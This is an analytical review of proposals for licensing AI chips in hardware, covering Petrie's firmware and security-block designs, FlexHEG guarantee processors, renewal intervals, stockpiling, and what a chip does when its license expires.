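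Rohlf (2024) raises a different objection in a critique of the RAND and CNAS reports, arguing that the cost of defeating a chip-based control should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A control that forces attackers to extract a unique key from each chip with special equipment would meet that standard, but one with a software flaw shared by every chip would not, because whoever finds the flaw can use it on all of them.

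In a hypothetical case where physically altering one chip costs $10,000, altering 10,000 chips costs $100 million. If finding a software flaw costs $10 million, that is $1,000 per chip across the same 10,000 chips, and the cost per chip falls as the number of chips rises. Petrie similarly gives priority to attacks that are cheap to repeat across thousands of chips. By that standard, a shared software flaw is a more serious problem for the firmware design than physical attack.

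Such flaws are fairly common in security software. Rohlf points out that the protected environments that run sensitive code are usually written in C, a language that makes memory errors easy to introduce. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* reports fourteen flaws in one Nvidia product, at least four in a firmware component called SROOT. One of those four could let an attacker run code.

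CNAS offered the iPhone's security processor as an encouraging example, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely withstood attacks. But Rohlf expects anyone trying to defeat export controls to invest far more than people who want to unlock a phone.

The best technical answer to Rohlf is to keep the critical code small. Petrie's check compares a few numbers and verifies a signature, which is far less than a whole protected environment does. O'Gara and colleagues think simple security components are good candidates for formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves as specified. The benefit depends on where the check runs. If it shares memory with the main firmware, a flaw elsewhere in that firmware could expose it, even if the check itself is carefully written.

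### Can refusing licenses force an update?

CNAS proposed that when somebody finds a flaw, the security module could leave users "no choice but to update". Licensing seems to make this possible. Suppose version 5 of the firmware has a flaw and version 6 fixes it. The issuer stops renewing licenses for chips that have not updated to version 6. An owner who depends on renewals must then update before the current license and any stored ones run out. Once the owner installs version 6, the chip burns fuses to raise its minimum version to 6, and version 5 will no longer start.

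For this to work, the issuer has to verify the minimum firmware version the chip will accept as well as the version it is running, because a chip running version 6 may still be able to go back to version 5. Petrie wants attestation reports to include the minimum version but is not sure that they currently do. Raising the minimum is not always automatic. On Nvidia's automotive chips, the company that builds the chip into its product decides whether the minimum can be raised after the sale.

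Forced updates also use up fuse bits, but slowly. A 32-step counter would last eight years at one forced update a quarter.

It is harder to get an owner to update a chip whose license check has already stopped working. The chip no longer needs licenses, so refusing to issue them gives the owner no reason to update, even though a flaw that disables the check is the one most in need of a patch. Rohlf anticipated something like this, arguing that patching would be difficult even where licenses come over a network, because the adversary has the chip.

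CNAS's separate module is a partial solution. If the flaw is in the main firmware and the module is sound, the module can still block the chip until the owner updates the firmware. An isolated module would need a way to detect that a newer version exists. Petrie's license format has no field for this, but the issuer could add one for the minimum firmware version. Flaws in the module's updatable code would remain a problem. An update cannot fix a flaw in permanent start-up memory like that of Hopper and Blackwell chips, so the lasting remedy for such a flaw is new hardware.

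Petrie recognises that a smuggler can also exploit a flaw in a later firmware release, even if the chip's original firmware was sound. A chip accepts any signed firmware at or above its minimum version, so a chip whose minimum is still 3 will run a flawed version 5 indefinitely. Lawful owners will raise the minimum to keep their licenses, but a smuggler who cannot get licenses anyway has no reason to. Every release therefore adds some risk for chips whose minimum is not yet above it, which is a good argument for releasing few versions and testing each one thoroughly.

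Forced updates work best against flaws that the manufacturer discovers early, on chips whose owners want to stay licensed. They do little against a well-funded group that holds smuggled chips and has found its own flaw. Rohlf's objection still holds for a check that runs only in firmware. Petrie recommends review by researchers independent of the manufacturers and a bug bounty, ideally funded by the manufacturers, that rewards people for reporting flaws privately. The bounty would have to compete with what a flaw is worth to someone with thousands of locked chips.

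## Checking fresh licenses in circuits throughout the chip

In the firmware design, one piece of code checks every license, and the chip permanently records which ones it has used. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes a design with neither feature. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, check licenses independently, and each license is valid for only one request from one block. The design suits only future chips because these circuits cannot be added after manufacture.

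### One license for one request

A security block starts with an allowance of zero every time the chip powers up. It generates a nonce, a long random number used only once, and holds it until a reply arrives. Other circuits pass the nonce to the chip's owner, who sends it to the issuer. The issuer signs a license for that nonce and returns it. The block verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and checks that the license matches the nonce it is holding. If both checks succeed, it raises its allowance by the amount granted. It then subtracts one for each operation it performs and stops at zero.

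Once a block moves on to a new nonce, it no longer accepts the old license, so the chip doesn't have to keep a record of used licenses. This means it needs no fuses that could run out and no license numbers to keep in order. If the power fails, the block loses both its nonce and its allowance, and any license still in transit won't work because it was issued for the lost nonce.

The drawback is that a chip has to contact the issuer after every restart. The firmware design lets the owner keep spare licenses on the chip, but this design doesn't, because the issuer cannot sign a license for a nonce that does not exist yet. After a power cut, every chip in a data center would be waiting for the issuer at once, so a network failure at that moment would be especially harmful. Losing the allowance at every restart does help against theft, because a thief has to unplug a chip to move it, and the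 chip then arrives with no allowance.

The nonces also have to be sent off-site. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data and concedes that this may worry owners, especially at air-gapped sites. Encrypted data looks as random as a nonce, so an operator can't tell by inspection whether a nonce contains stolen information. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks send 16 kilobytes per renewal and 10,000 blocks send 160 kilobytes. That is far smaller than the weights of a large model, but large enough to contain a password or an encryption key.

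Some secure sites use a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. In *flexHEG*, a talk on a rival design, Dalrymple (2025) argues that governance hardware should work behind such a link, so that securing a very dangerous AI system does not open a channel for it to leak data. A fresh-request design cannot work there because the chip must send its request out, but stored licenses can, since the issuer can address them to identity numbers it already has.

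### How unlikely a repeated nonce is

If a block ever repeated a nonce, an old license would work again. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces, which allow about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> different values. He estimates how many licenses the issuer might already have signed by assuming 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licenses per block per day for five years.

The paper gives the total as 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, but those inputs multiply to 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The printed total is consistent with 10,000 blocks per chip, a figure the paper uses elsewhere. The conclusion holds with either total. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10<sup>-26</sup> with the smaller total and 10<sup>-25</sup> with the larger. Even the chance that any two of 36.5 trillion nonces match is only about two in a trillion.

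These odds assume truly random numbers, and a faulty generator could repeat a number much sooner. Petrie proposes ring oscillators, small loops of logic gates that produce unpredictable signals, and cites a design that needs about 70 transistors. Combining several sources in each block would protect against a bias in one of them.

### What a security block controls

Each block performs a small function the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the allowance runs out, the switch stops passing data. Designers can choose from many such functions, so they can put blocks where signals arrive early enough that the extra circuitry won't slow the chip.

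The route that carries nonces out and licenses in has to work while the rest of the chip is locked. Petrie suggests running it on a small controller of the kind Nvidia chips already contain. Because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, a faulty controller could delay a license but not forge one, so it needs less protection than the blocks do.

Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. Petrie chose ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, and cites a compact circuit for it with just under 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add 400 million, or 0.5%. Petrie gives the same percentage for area, which assumes that transistors are as dense in the blocks as in the rest of the chip. The count leaves out the wiring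 to each block. Petrie acknowledges that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical design even though they take up little space.

The issuer's public key is built into the circuit, so nobody can replace it or install the wrong one after manufacture. This becomes a problem if the matching private key leaks, because chips already sold can't be given a new public key, whereas a firmware update could replace a key stored in firmware. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit how many chips one leak affects.

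Ansari discusses the blocks as a form of compute metering, but they would be a poor meter for the whole chip because each block counts only its own operations. A busy adder would use up its allowance well before a rarely used switch, and because the chip needs both, the busiest block would determine how long a license lasted. An issuer could grant enough for the busiest block, but the counts still would not add up to a total in FLOP.

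### Why many checks favour the defender

In computer security, an attacker usually needs only one weakness, while the defender has to protect against all of them. Petrie argues that chip locking can reverse this. If the chip needs every function that the blocks control, an attacker has to get past every block without damaging any of those functions.

If an attacker could cleanly disable any given block 99.9% of the time, a single block would offer almost no protection. With 1,000 blocks, the attacker would cleanly disable all of them on 37% of chips. With 10,000, the figure falls to one chip in about 22,000.

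The cost also grows with the number of chips, which meets the standard Rohlf set for chip-based controls. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary Petrie considers has a budget of $1 billion, which comes to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, or $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks.

The calculation depends on the chip needing every block, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to circumvent every block, and in another that the attacker would have to disable a majority. If a majority were enough, the attacker in the example would succeed on practically every chip. Manufacturers often sell large chips with a few defective units switched off, so a chip can be useful with some parts missing. This makes Petrie's proposed audit of the chip's layout essential, since it would confirm that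 every path for computation or data passes through several blocks.

The calculation also assumes that blocks fail independently, but 10,000 copies of one circuit share any mistake in its design. Rohlf raises the same objection about shared software flaws. Petrie recommends keeping the blocks simple enough for formal verification and using several types from independent designers. Blocks could also run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance would not affect them all at once, and reset their allowance to zero if they detect interference. Placing a block's security transistors beside the function they control makes physical alteration more likely to break the chip. Auditors would take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to check for changes made in the factory.

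Redundancy adds a risk for lawful owners, because a fault in any block could stop a chip. If one block in a million failed, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure. Petrie expects the usual methods for checking chip components to keep this risk low. This expectation is fairly convincing for manufacturing defects, since the blocks add only 0.5% to the transistors that have to work. A design error would be much more serious, because it could affect every chip of that model and no update could rewire the circuit.

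### Mixing different kinds of block

Petrie proposes combining the main design with variants that rely on different assumptions.

| Kind of block | What a valid license contains | What the block can do without | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | A signature for a random nonce | Secrets stored on the chip | Relies on random numbers and public-key cryptography |
| No random numbers | A signature for the block's ID and a license count | A random number generator | Uses up one permanent memory bit per license |
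| No public-key cryptography | A code made from a random nonce with a secret key | Public-key algorithms | The block and the issuer must both protect the key |
| No cryptography | Secret bits selected by a random nonce | Any cryptographic algorithm | Every license reveals part of the secret |

The variant without random numbers avoids relying on a generator whose quality is difficult to verify. Its nonces are unique because the count goes up with every license, but the block must keep that count in permanent memory, whereas the main design avoids keeping a lasting record.

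A large enough quantum computer might break today's common public-key algorithms, and experts are still reviewing the replacements. Petrie therefore suggests that some blocks use AES-256, a cipher in which both sides hold the same secret key. Each block needs its own key, so that extracting one key does not unlock the other blocks. If all 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips worked this way, the issuer would have to guard about 320 gigabytes of keys. The keys would be easy to store, but a thief who copied them could license every chip.

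In the variant without cryptography, the factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the issuer a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid license has to supply them. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses over five years, enough for monthly renewals and roughly 40 restarts. At worst, those licenses reveal 5,000 bits, or half the secret. About 25 of the 50 bits in the next license would then still be unknown, leaving 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible combinations. If the block allows one attempt a second, trying them all takes about a year. But 25 is an average, and some nonces will select fewer unknown bits, so a cautious designer would store more than 10,000 bits.

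If a chip mixes different kinds of block, a flaw in one kind leaves the others working, and the chip still can't run without licenses for them. Petrie also proposes varying the public-key algorithms and the physical layout. The disadvantage of mixing is that a lawful owner needs valid licenses for every kind of block, so a problem with any one of them can stop the chip.

### FlexHEG's single guarantee processor

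A competing approach puts all the checking in one well-protected place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a much smaller chip called a guarantee processor. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work, and the design is usually known as FlexHEG. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect, encrypt or block the data and instructions that pass through.

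The processor could enforce many rules, including licensing. It could require a current license for any use of the chip, or only for particular actions such as very large training runs. Its specification includes a reliable clock, so licenses could expire on a date. Its firmware could also expire. In one example, the processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs an update every three months. Dalrymple, who originated the concept, describes much more frequent updates, with signed rules broadcast perhaps every ten minutes. A site could receive the broadcast without sending anything out.

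Unlike security blocks, a guarantee processor could also count the computation behind a particular model. Each processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations produced them. The next processor would add its own operations and pass the total along. A license could then allow a training run up to a set number of FLOP, even if the run was spread over thousands of chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge open problems, such as computation hidden in what appears to be training data.

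Inspecting and encrypting all this traffic takes work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's computing power:

- about 0.5% for traffic over PCIe, the chip's connection to the rest of the server
- about 3% for traffic over the fast links between chips
- about 11% for traffic between the processor and its memory

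These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits might do better. The figures are a reason to place the guarantee processor further from the AI chip's core, where less data passes. But the further out it sits, the more hardware the enclosure has to protect.

The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, would detect a break-in. The device would then erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip. Companies already sell small security processors in such enclosures, but an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or coolant through without letting tools in. Replacing failed parts is also a problem, because it is safer never to open a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per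 device hard to estimate.

Researchers also disagree about whether the guarantee processor should be a separate chip. In the interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) preferred a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a section of a proprietary AI chip, and because the same processor could work with different AI chips. A major drawback they recognised is that someone could divert AI chips before the factory added the guarantee processor. Pairing the two cryptographically, so that the AI chip works only with its own guarantee processor, would address this. Dalrymple later said that the processor could share a die with the AI chip, and that the original plan had a separate chip because the team expected to demonstrate it with an existing Nvidia processor.

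Security blocks are part of the AI chip from the start, so nobody can divert the chip without them. But a government that distrusts the manufacturer would have to investigate the design and production of the whole chip, not just a small open-source processor.

### Three architectures compared

Ansari compares these two designs with a cheaper option, adapting the performance counters that AI chips already have.

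| Architecture | Main strength | Main weakness | Use Ansari suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed security blocks | Redundancy | No single tamper-proof boundary around the blocks | None specified |
| One guarantee processor in an enclosure | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure | International verification |
| Adapted existing counters | Lowest cost | Weakest against a determined adversary | Domestic rules with cooperative cloud providers |

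The first two designs could be made stronger than the table suggests. Petrie lists a secure enclosure as one possible protection for a chip with security blocks. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when the processors disagree. They caution that extra processors may increase the risk of a compromised one sabotaging the chip.

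Ansari also writes that published work has not yet addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce its performance. Petrie and Aarne's encryption estimates partly answer this, but they don't show how much the extra step would delay data on a working chip.

Ansari's recommendation to start with existing counters and develop enclosed processors for international agreements makes sense for verification, where a regulator needs trustworthy records. It is less convincing for locking stolen or smuggled chips. Existing counters are weak against an owner who wants to defeat them, and a guarantee processor's versatility adds little when it only has to decide whether the chip may run. Security blocks suit that job better, provided the chip needs all of them to run.

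### What exists so far

As far as Ansari's review shows, nobody had published a working prototype of the security blocks or of a complete FlexHEG device by April 2026. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that on-chip mechanisms lack functional prototypes. Petrie's paper reports no chip layout or simulation, and its transistor counts come from published circuits for the individual parts.

FlexHEG has got a little further. The 2024 interim report described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was not intended to meet all the security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the project demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024 and received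 about $4 million that month, but no FlexHEG projects were active by about the start of 2026. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which does much less than a sealed processor that controls everything entering and leaving the chip.

The closest related circuit design comes from a student project. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) implemented and verified a design for two GPU platforms that cuts off computation when an authenticated stop signal arrives, not when a license expires.

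## Setting the renewal interval

A short renewal interval stops a stolen or smuggled chip sooner, while a long one reduces paperwork, traffic and accidental stoppages. O'Gara and colleagues list the size of each license as an open research question. Most proposals that name an interval give only a brief argument for it.

The accident risk grows with the number of renewals. Suppose one renewal in a million fails and nobody fixes it in time. A company with 100,000 chips would then lose a chip about every ten weeks with weekly licenses, and about every ten days with daily ones. If all the chips were working on one training run, each loss could interrupt the whole run.

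### How long a refused chip can run

After a refusal, a chip can still use the rest of its current allowance and any licenses in stock. If each license lasts *L* days and the owner may hold *n* unused ones, the chip can run for at most (*n* + 1) × *L* more days. With weekly licenses and four in reserve, that maximum is five weeks, which applies only if the refusal comes just after the chip starts a new license. If the refusal comes at a random moment, the chip has four and a half weeks left on average. A grace period after expiry would add to either figure.

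The same reserve of licenses protects lawful owners when they can't reach the issuer. If the connection fails just as a chip's current license expires, the chip has only its reserve, so four weekly licenses guarantee four weeks of operation. A chip that the issuer refuses to renew can use up its current license as well as its reserve, so it can run for at most one license period longer than that guaranteed time. With a four-week reserve, the maximum is eight weeks for four-week licenses, five weeks for weekly licenses and 29 days for daily ones. Shortening licenses below about a week therefore achieves little unless the issuer also reduces the reserve.

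The renewal interval is measured in days of running, not calendar days. Switching a chip off forfeits the license in use, but unused licenses counted in clock cycles don't run down while the chip is off. A smuggler could therefore store a chip with four weeks of unused licenses for a year and still get four weeks of use from it. An expiry date would prevent this if the chip had a trustworthy clock.

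In five weeks, 10,000 H100s could do enough computation to train a model that the EU's AI Act would presume to pose systemic risk. Petrie's sample license lasts an H100 about a week and covers roughly 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP if the chip performs 40% of the operations possible in each cycle. Five such licenses on each of the 10,000 chips would allow 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just above the Act's threshold. With no reserve, each chip would have one license, and the total would be 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

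The five weeks also start only when the issuer stops sending licenses, which may be long after the chips disappear. The United States requires one class of approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). If an issuer relied on those reports alone, a dishonest owner could keep getting licenses for missing chips for six months, and the chips could then run for five more weeks. Daily licenses, still with four in reserve, would reduce the five weeks to five days but leave the six months unchanged.

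Inspections don't always help an issuer notice missing chips sooner. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already left. An issuer that takes months to notice missing chips would gain more from better checks than from shortening the renewal interval from a week to a day.

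### Stockpiling

A limit on the reserve works only if the issuer knows how many unused licenses an owner has. Suppose the issuer sends every chip one license a week, and one chip runs only half the time. After a year it has used 26 of its 52 licenses, so the owner has six months of running time in reserve without having tried to hoard. Petrie warns that owners might also save licenses deliberately so they could keep working if the issuer halted approvals.

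Petrie's remedy is for the issuer to require attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more. The chip could sign a report giving the number of the last license it started. If the issuer has sent licenses up to number 16 and the chip reports number 12, four are outstanding. An issuer that allows four in reserve would hold back number 17 until the chip reported that it had started number 13. An old report wouldn't help the owner, because it would show a lower number, making more licenses appear outstanding.

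The remedy depends on a usage record the owner can't alter and a signing key they can't extract. It may be unavailable on chips with limited attestation, such as the A100 boards that Nvidia sold without a separate security chip. Petrie rates this kind of attestation as only medium in importance. That seems too low for a scheme meant to support a pause, since the stock of unused licenses determines how soon a pause takes effect.

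In the fresh-request design, owners cannot store licenses, but they could still build up allowance by renewing more often than necessary. Each security block in Petrie's 2025 paper adds a new license's allowance to whatever remains. The issuer could limit what it grants to each chip, but it would need separate proof of which chip sent a request, because a random nonce does not identify the chip. A maximum balance built into the block would be simpler. In either case, the balance disappears when the chip loses power.

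### What the chip's memory allows

A fuse counter uses one bit per license, so a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years can start a new license every 18 days on average. Petrie guesses that existing chips have tens or hundreds of unused bits, a range that would allow very different renewal intervals.

| Spare fuse bits | Shortest average interval over five years | Longest run after refusal, with one license in reserve |
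|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 100 | 18 days | 37 days |
| 300 | 6 days | 12 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 2 days |

Daily licenses for five years need 1,826 bits. Petrie's figure of 2,000 leaves 174 bits for restarts, which use one bit each, so it allows about three restarts a month.

Restarts matter more when bits are scarce. If an owner restarts a chip every month, 18-day licenses use two bits a month, and 100 bits run out after 50 months. The chip then cannot record another license, so it stops working permanently, even if its owner has broken no rule. This owner would be better off with 31-day licenses, which would use only about 60 bits in five years.

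But longer licenses let a chip run for longer after the issuer refuses renewal. With 18-day licenses, the issuer could limit this period to about five weeks by allowing only one license in reserve.

The main version of the fresh-request design has no limit of this kind. In Petrie's variant without cryptography, 10,000 secret bits last five years with monthly renewal, but daily renewal would need more than 180,000 bits per block. A chip that mixes both kinds of block normally stops when the shorter licenses run out, so the monthly blocks would determine how long it can run only if the other blocks' protection failed.

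### The issuer's workload

Every security block needs its own signature. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses a day, so the issuer would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

A worldwide scheme may have to cover more than a million chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

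| Licenses | Signatures a second, 1 million chips | Signatures a second, 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One per chip, weekly | 1.7 | 33 |
| One per chip, daily | 12 | 230 |
| 1,000 blocks per chip, weekly | 1,700 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 blocks per chip, twice a day | 23,000 | 470,000 |

A modern server can produce tens of thousands of ECDSA signatures a second, so the average load is manageable even in the last row. But Petrie wants the issuer to keep its private key in hardware security modules, devices built to use a key without exposing it. The issuer would need enough of these modules to handle the traffic, and if several bodies had to sign each license, each body would need its own modules.

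Peak demand is a bigger problem. If each chip has 1,000 blocks, a data center with 100,000 chips needs 100 million licenses before its chips can work again after a power cut. An issuer that could sign 23,000 licenses a second would take 72 minutes to sign them all, even if it did nothing else. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would take 12 hours. An issuer could instead sign one message covering all of a chip's nonces, but each block would need extra circuitry to find its own nonce in the message.

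Frequent renewal also sends more unreadable data out of a secure site. At 16 kilobytes per renewal, 100,000 chips renewing twice a day send out 3.2 gigabytes of nonces a day. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If the nonces concealed stolen data, a thief could get a copy of that model out in about ten months, or in about 12 years with weekly renewal.

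### Intervals in the proposals

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, to outlast network failures. The paper also assumes two licenses a day, which could be compatible with this recommendation if the first license after a restart granted several days of use and each later one replaced only the half day that the chip had just used. The chip would then always have several days of use left.

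Neither the 2024 paper nor CNAS sets a renewal interval. Petrie leaves the number of licenses per chip to the regulator, who would balance the burden on owners against the ability to halt chips in an emergency. Owners of disconnected sites have less choice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests renewing licenses whenever a connection or physical delivery is available, so a site with fortnightly deliveries needs at least two weeks' worth of licenses in each delivery.

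Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead give each chip a fixed budget of operations. Busy chips would need renewal more often than idle ones, so the issuer would deal most often with the heaviest users. The issuer could normally approve renewals automatically and refuse them only in cases such as a chip having moved to a prohibited country. This would limit paperwork even if the budgets were small.

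*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for licenses that last for either a period of time or an amount of computation, with renewal depending on a check. For example, the regulator might compare snapshots of a chip's memory with the owner's declared record of its activity. If that comparison takes a week, most daily renewals would rely on old evidence.

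### Short-lived certificates on the web

Secure websites already use expiring signatures. When a browser opens a site, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers stop accepting a certificate after its end date, so the site's owner has to keep getting new ones.

The maximum lifetime of these certificates has fallen from 60 months to 39 and later to 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces it in stages to 47 days by March 2029. The forum is a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers. Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted supported it.

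The current maximum certificate lifetime is 200 days. DigiCert keeps its limit one day below the industry's and will reduce it from 199 days to 99 on March 1, 2027. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the organisation has issued 90-day certificates since 2015, and they still make up the vast majority of its output. It now offers optional six-day certificates and will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

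One reason for the change is similar to Petrie's case for a deadman's switch. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, for instance after a thief steals the site's private key, but the news may not reach every browser. The CA/Browser Forum calls expiry "incredibly reliable" by comparison. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the wider release of Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates and argued that they greatly shorten the exposure after such a theft, which can last up to 90 days with an ordinary certificate.

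The web's experience also suggests automating renewal before shortening the interval. Let's Encrypt chose 90-day certificates because they were short enough to encourage automation but long enough for owners to renew by hand. McPherrin writes that it still has no plan to make six-day certificates the default, because not everyone is ready for them. An issuer of chip licenses could start with monthly licenses and shorten them as owners automated their renewals. The chip would not need to change if it had enough fuse bits, because every license states its own allowance.

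The forum also sets a separate limit on the age of the evidence behind a certificate. By 2029, a certificate may last up to 47 days, but an issuer may reuse a check of who controls the website's address for only 10 days. A chip licensing scheme needs a similar rule. If the issuer renews licenses weekly but checks the chips' locations only twice a year, most renewals will rely on evidence that is months old.

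Certificate expiry is reliable because visitors' browsers enforce it, and the website's owner doesn't control those browsers. A chip license depends on a check inside hardware that the owner possesses, so the comparison is weak evidence of how secure a license would be against that owner.

A missed renewal could also do more harm to an AI chip than to a website. A website's server keeps running after its certificate expires, and its owner can go to another issuer. A chip whose license expires may stop working entirely, and there may be only one issuer that can renew it. Some AI chips, unlike public websites, are also deliberately kept offline. The web is therefore evidence that frequent automatic renewal can work on a large scale, but not that an AI data center could safely depend on it.

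### Matching the interval to the setting

For trusted domestic operators, an accidental stoppage is more likely than diversion, and a regulator can also act through the courts. Monthly licenses with two in reserve guarantee two months of operation if renewals stop, and they need so few fuse bits that some existing chips might have enough. The reserve would be too large for a scheme meant to impose a sudden pause.

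Exports at risk of diversion justify weekly licenses with only one in reserve. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, as underfunded and dependent on outdated technology, so routine renewals would have to be automatic. They also discuss estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. An issuer could require that test at every renewal, which would make a short interval much more useful. It could also ship chips without licenses and send the first license only after the chips respond from the approved site.

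An agreement between rivals has to account for the size of each side's fleet. A million H100s running at 40% of their peak rate perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days. If every chip held a month's allowance, a country that broke the agreement could perform about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before its chips stopped. This is a reason for daily renewal with very little allowance in reserve, but each side would then have to accept that a dispute could shut down its data centers within days.

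The intervals below are starting points based on these calculations, and nobody has tested them on a working scheme.

| Setting | Renewal interval | Licenses in reserve | Longest run after refusal | What the scheme needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted domestic operators | 30 days | 2 | 90 days | About 60 fuse bits over five years, plus some for restarts |
| Exports at risk of diversion | 7 days | 1 | 14 days | About 260 fuse bits plus some for restarts, attested use, automatic renewal and regular location checks |
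| Agreement between rivals | 1 day, or the same amount of work in operations | 2, or an equal balance on the chip | 3 days | About 2,000 fuse bits or a fresh-request design, and automated compliance checks |

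## Deciding what a chip does when its license runs out

A chip fails closed if it stops working when it has no valid license, and fails open if it keeps working. Both of Petrie's designs fail closed, as does the security module that CNAS proposed. The RAND working paper's scheme is milder and, according to Ansari, cuts a chip to 1% of its computational performance when its license expires. Al Ramiah and colleagues would accept either a shutdown or a severe slowdown.

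If chips stop computing when their licenses run out (fail closed), lawful owners lose the use of them whenever a renewal message is lost or the issuer has a fault. Letting chips keep running (fail open) avoids these interruptions, but it also lets smuggled chips keep computing.

### Five possible responses

| Response to expiry | Smuggler | Honest operator who misses a renewal | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
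| Stop at once | Loses the chip when its allowance ends | Loses unsaved work and waits for a license | Finds an idle chip |
| Finish the current job | Gains time by running one very long job | Loses no work | Has to judge whether the job is genuine |
| Run through a grace period | Gains the length of the grace period | Has time to fix the fault | Has to work out how much grace remains |
| Throttle | Keeps a small share of the chip's speed | Can still do light work | Finds a slow chip that still runs programs |
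| Continue and report | Keeps full use by blocking the reports | Notices almost nothing | Hears from cooperative sites only |

Stopping at once is the simplest response to build, and as O'Gara and colleagues point out, secure boot already works in a similar way.

A rule that lets a chip finish its current job is hard to apply because the chip can't easily detect where a job ends. It receives a stream of short programs, and only the owner's software treats them as one training run, which may last for months. Designers would have to cap the extra time, which would turn the rule into a grace period. Training software also saves its progress regularly, so a long run rarely needs to finish without interruption.

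A grace period lengthens a smuggled chip's working life just as a longer license would. Unlike a longer license, it warns a lawful owner about a missed renewal, provided the chip reports the problem or visibly slows down. The grace period must also be tied to a license the chip has already accepted. Otherwise every restart would begin a new grace period, and the license would never really expire. This matters most in the fresh-request design, because the chip retains no data after a power cut.

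One solution is to make the grace period part of the allowance. The chip could drop to half speed when a fifth of its allowance remains and it has no other license waiting. A restart would then erase the grace period along with the rest of the allowance, and the chip would need no extra memory to track it.

### What a throttled chip can still do

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many chips the owner has. The table shows how long a fleet of H100s would take to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, if each chip achieved 40% of the peak speed still available to it.

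| Speed after expiry | 10,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10% | 293 days | 3 days |
| 1% | 8 years | 29 days |

Limiting chips to 1% of full speed would make 10,000 smuggled chips almost useless for training a large model. It would do much less to a country that had broken an agreement and had a million chips, because those chips together would still match 10,000 running at full speed.

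A limit set as a percentage of a chip's speed also becomes looser as chips improve. One percent of a Rubin chip's 4-bit speed is 350 trillion operations per second, about a third of an H100's full 16-bit speed. A fixed limit in operations per second would work better across chip generations.

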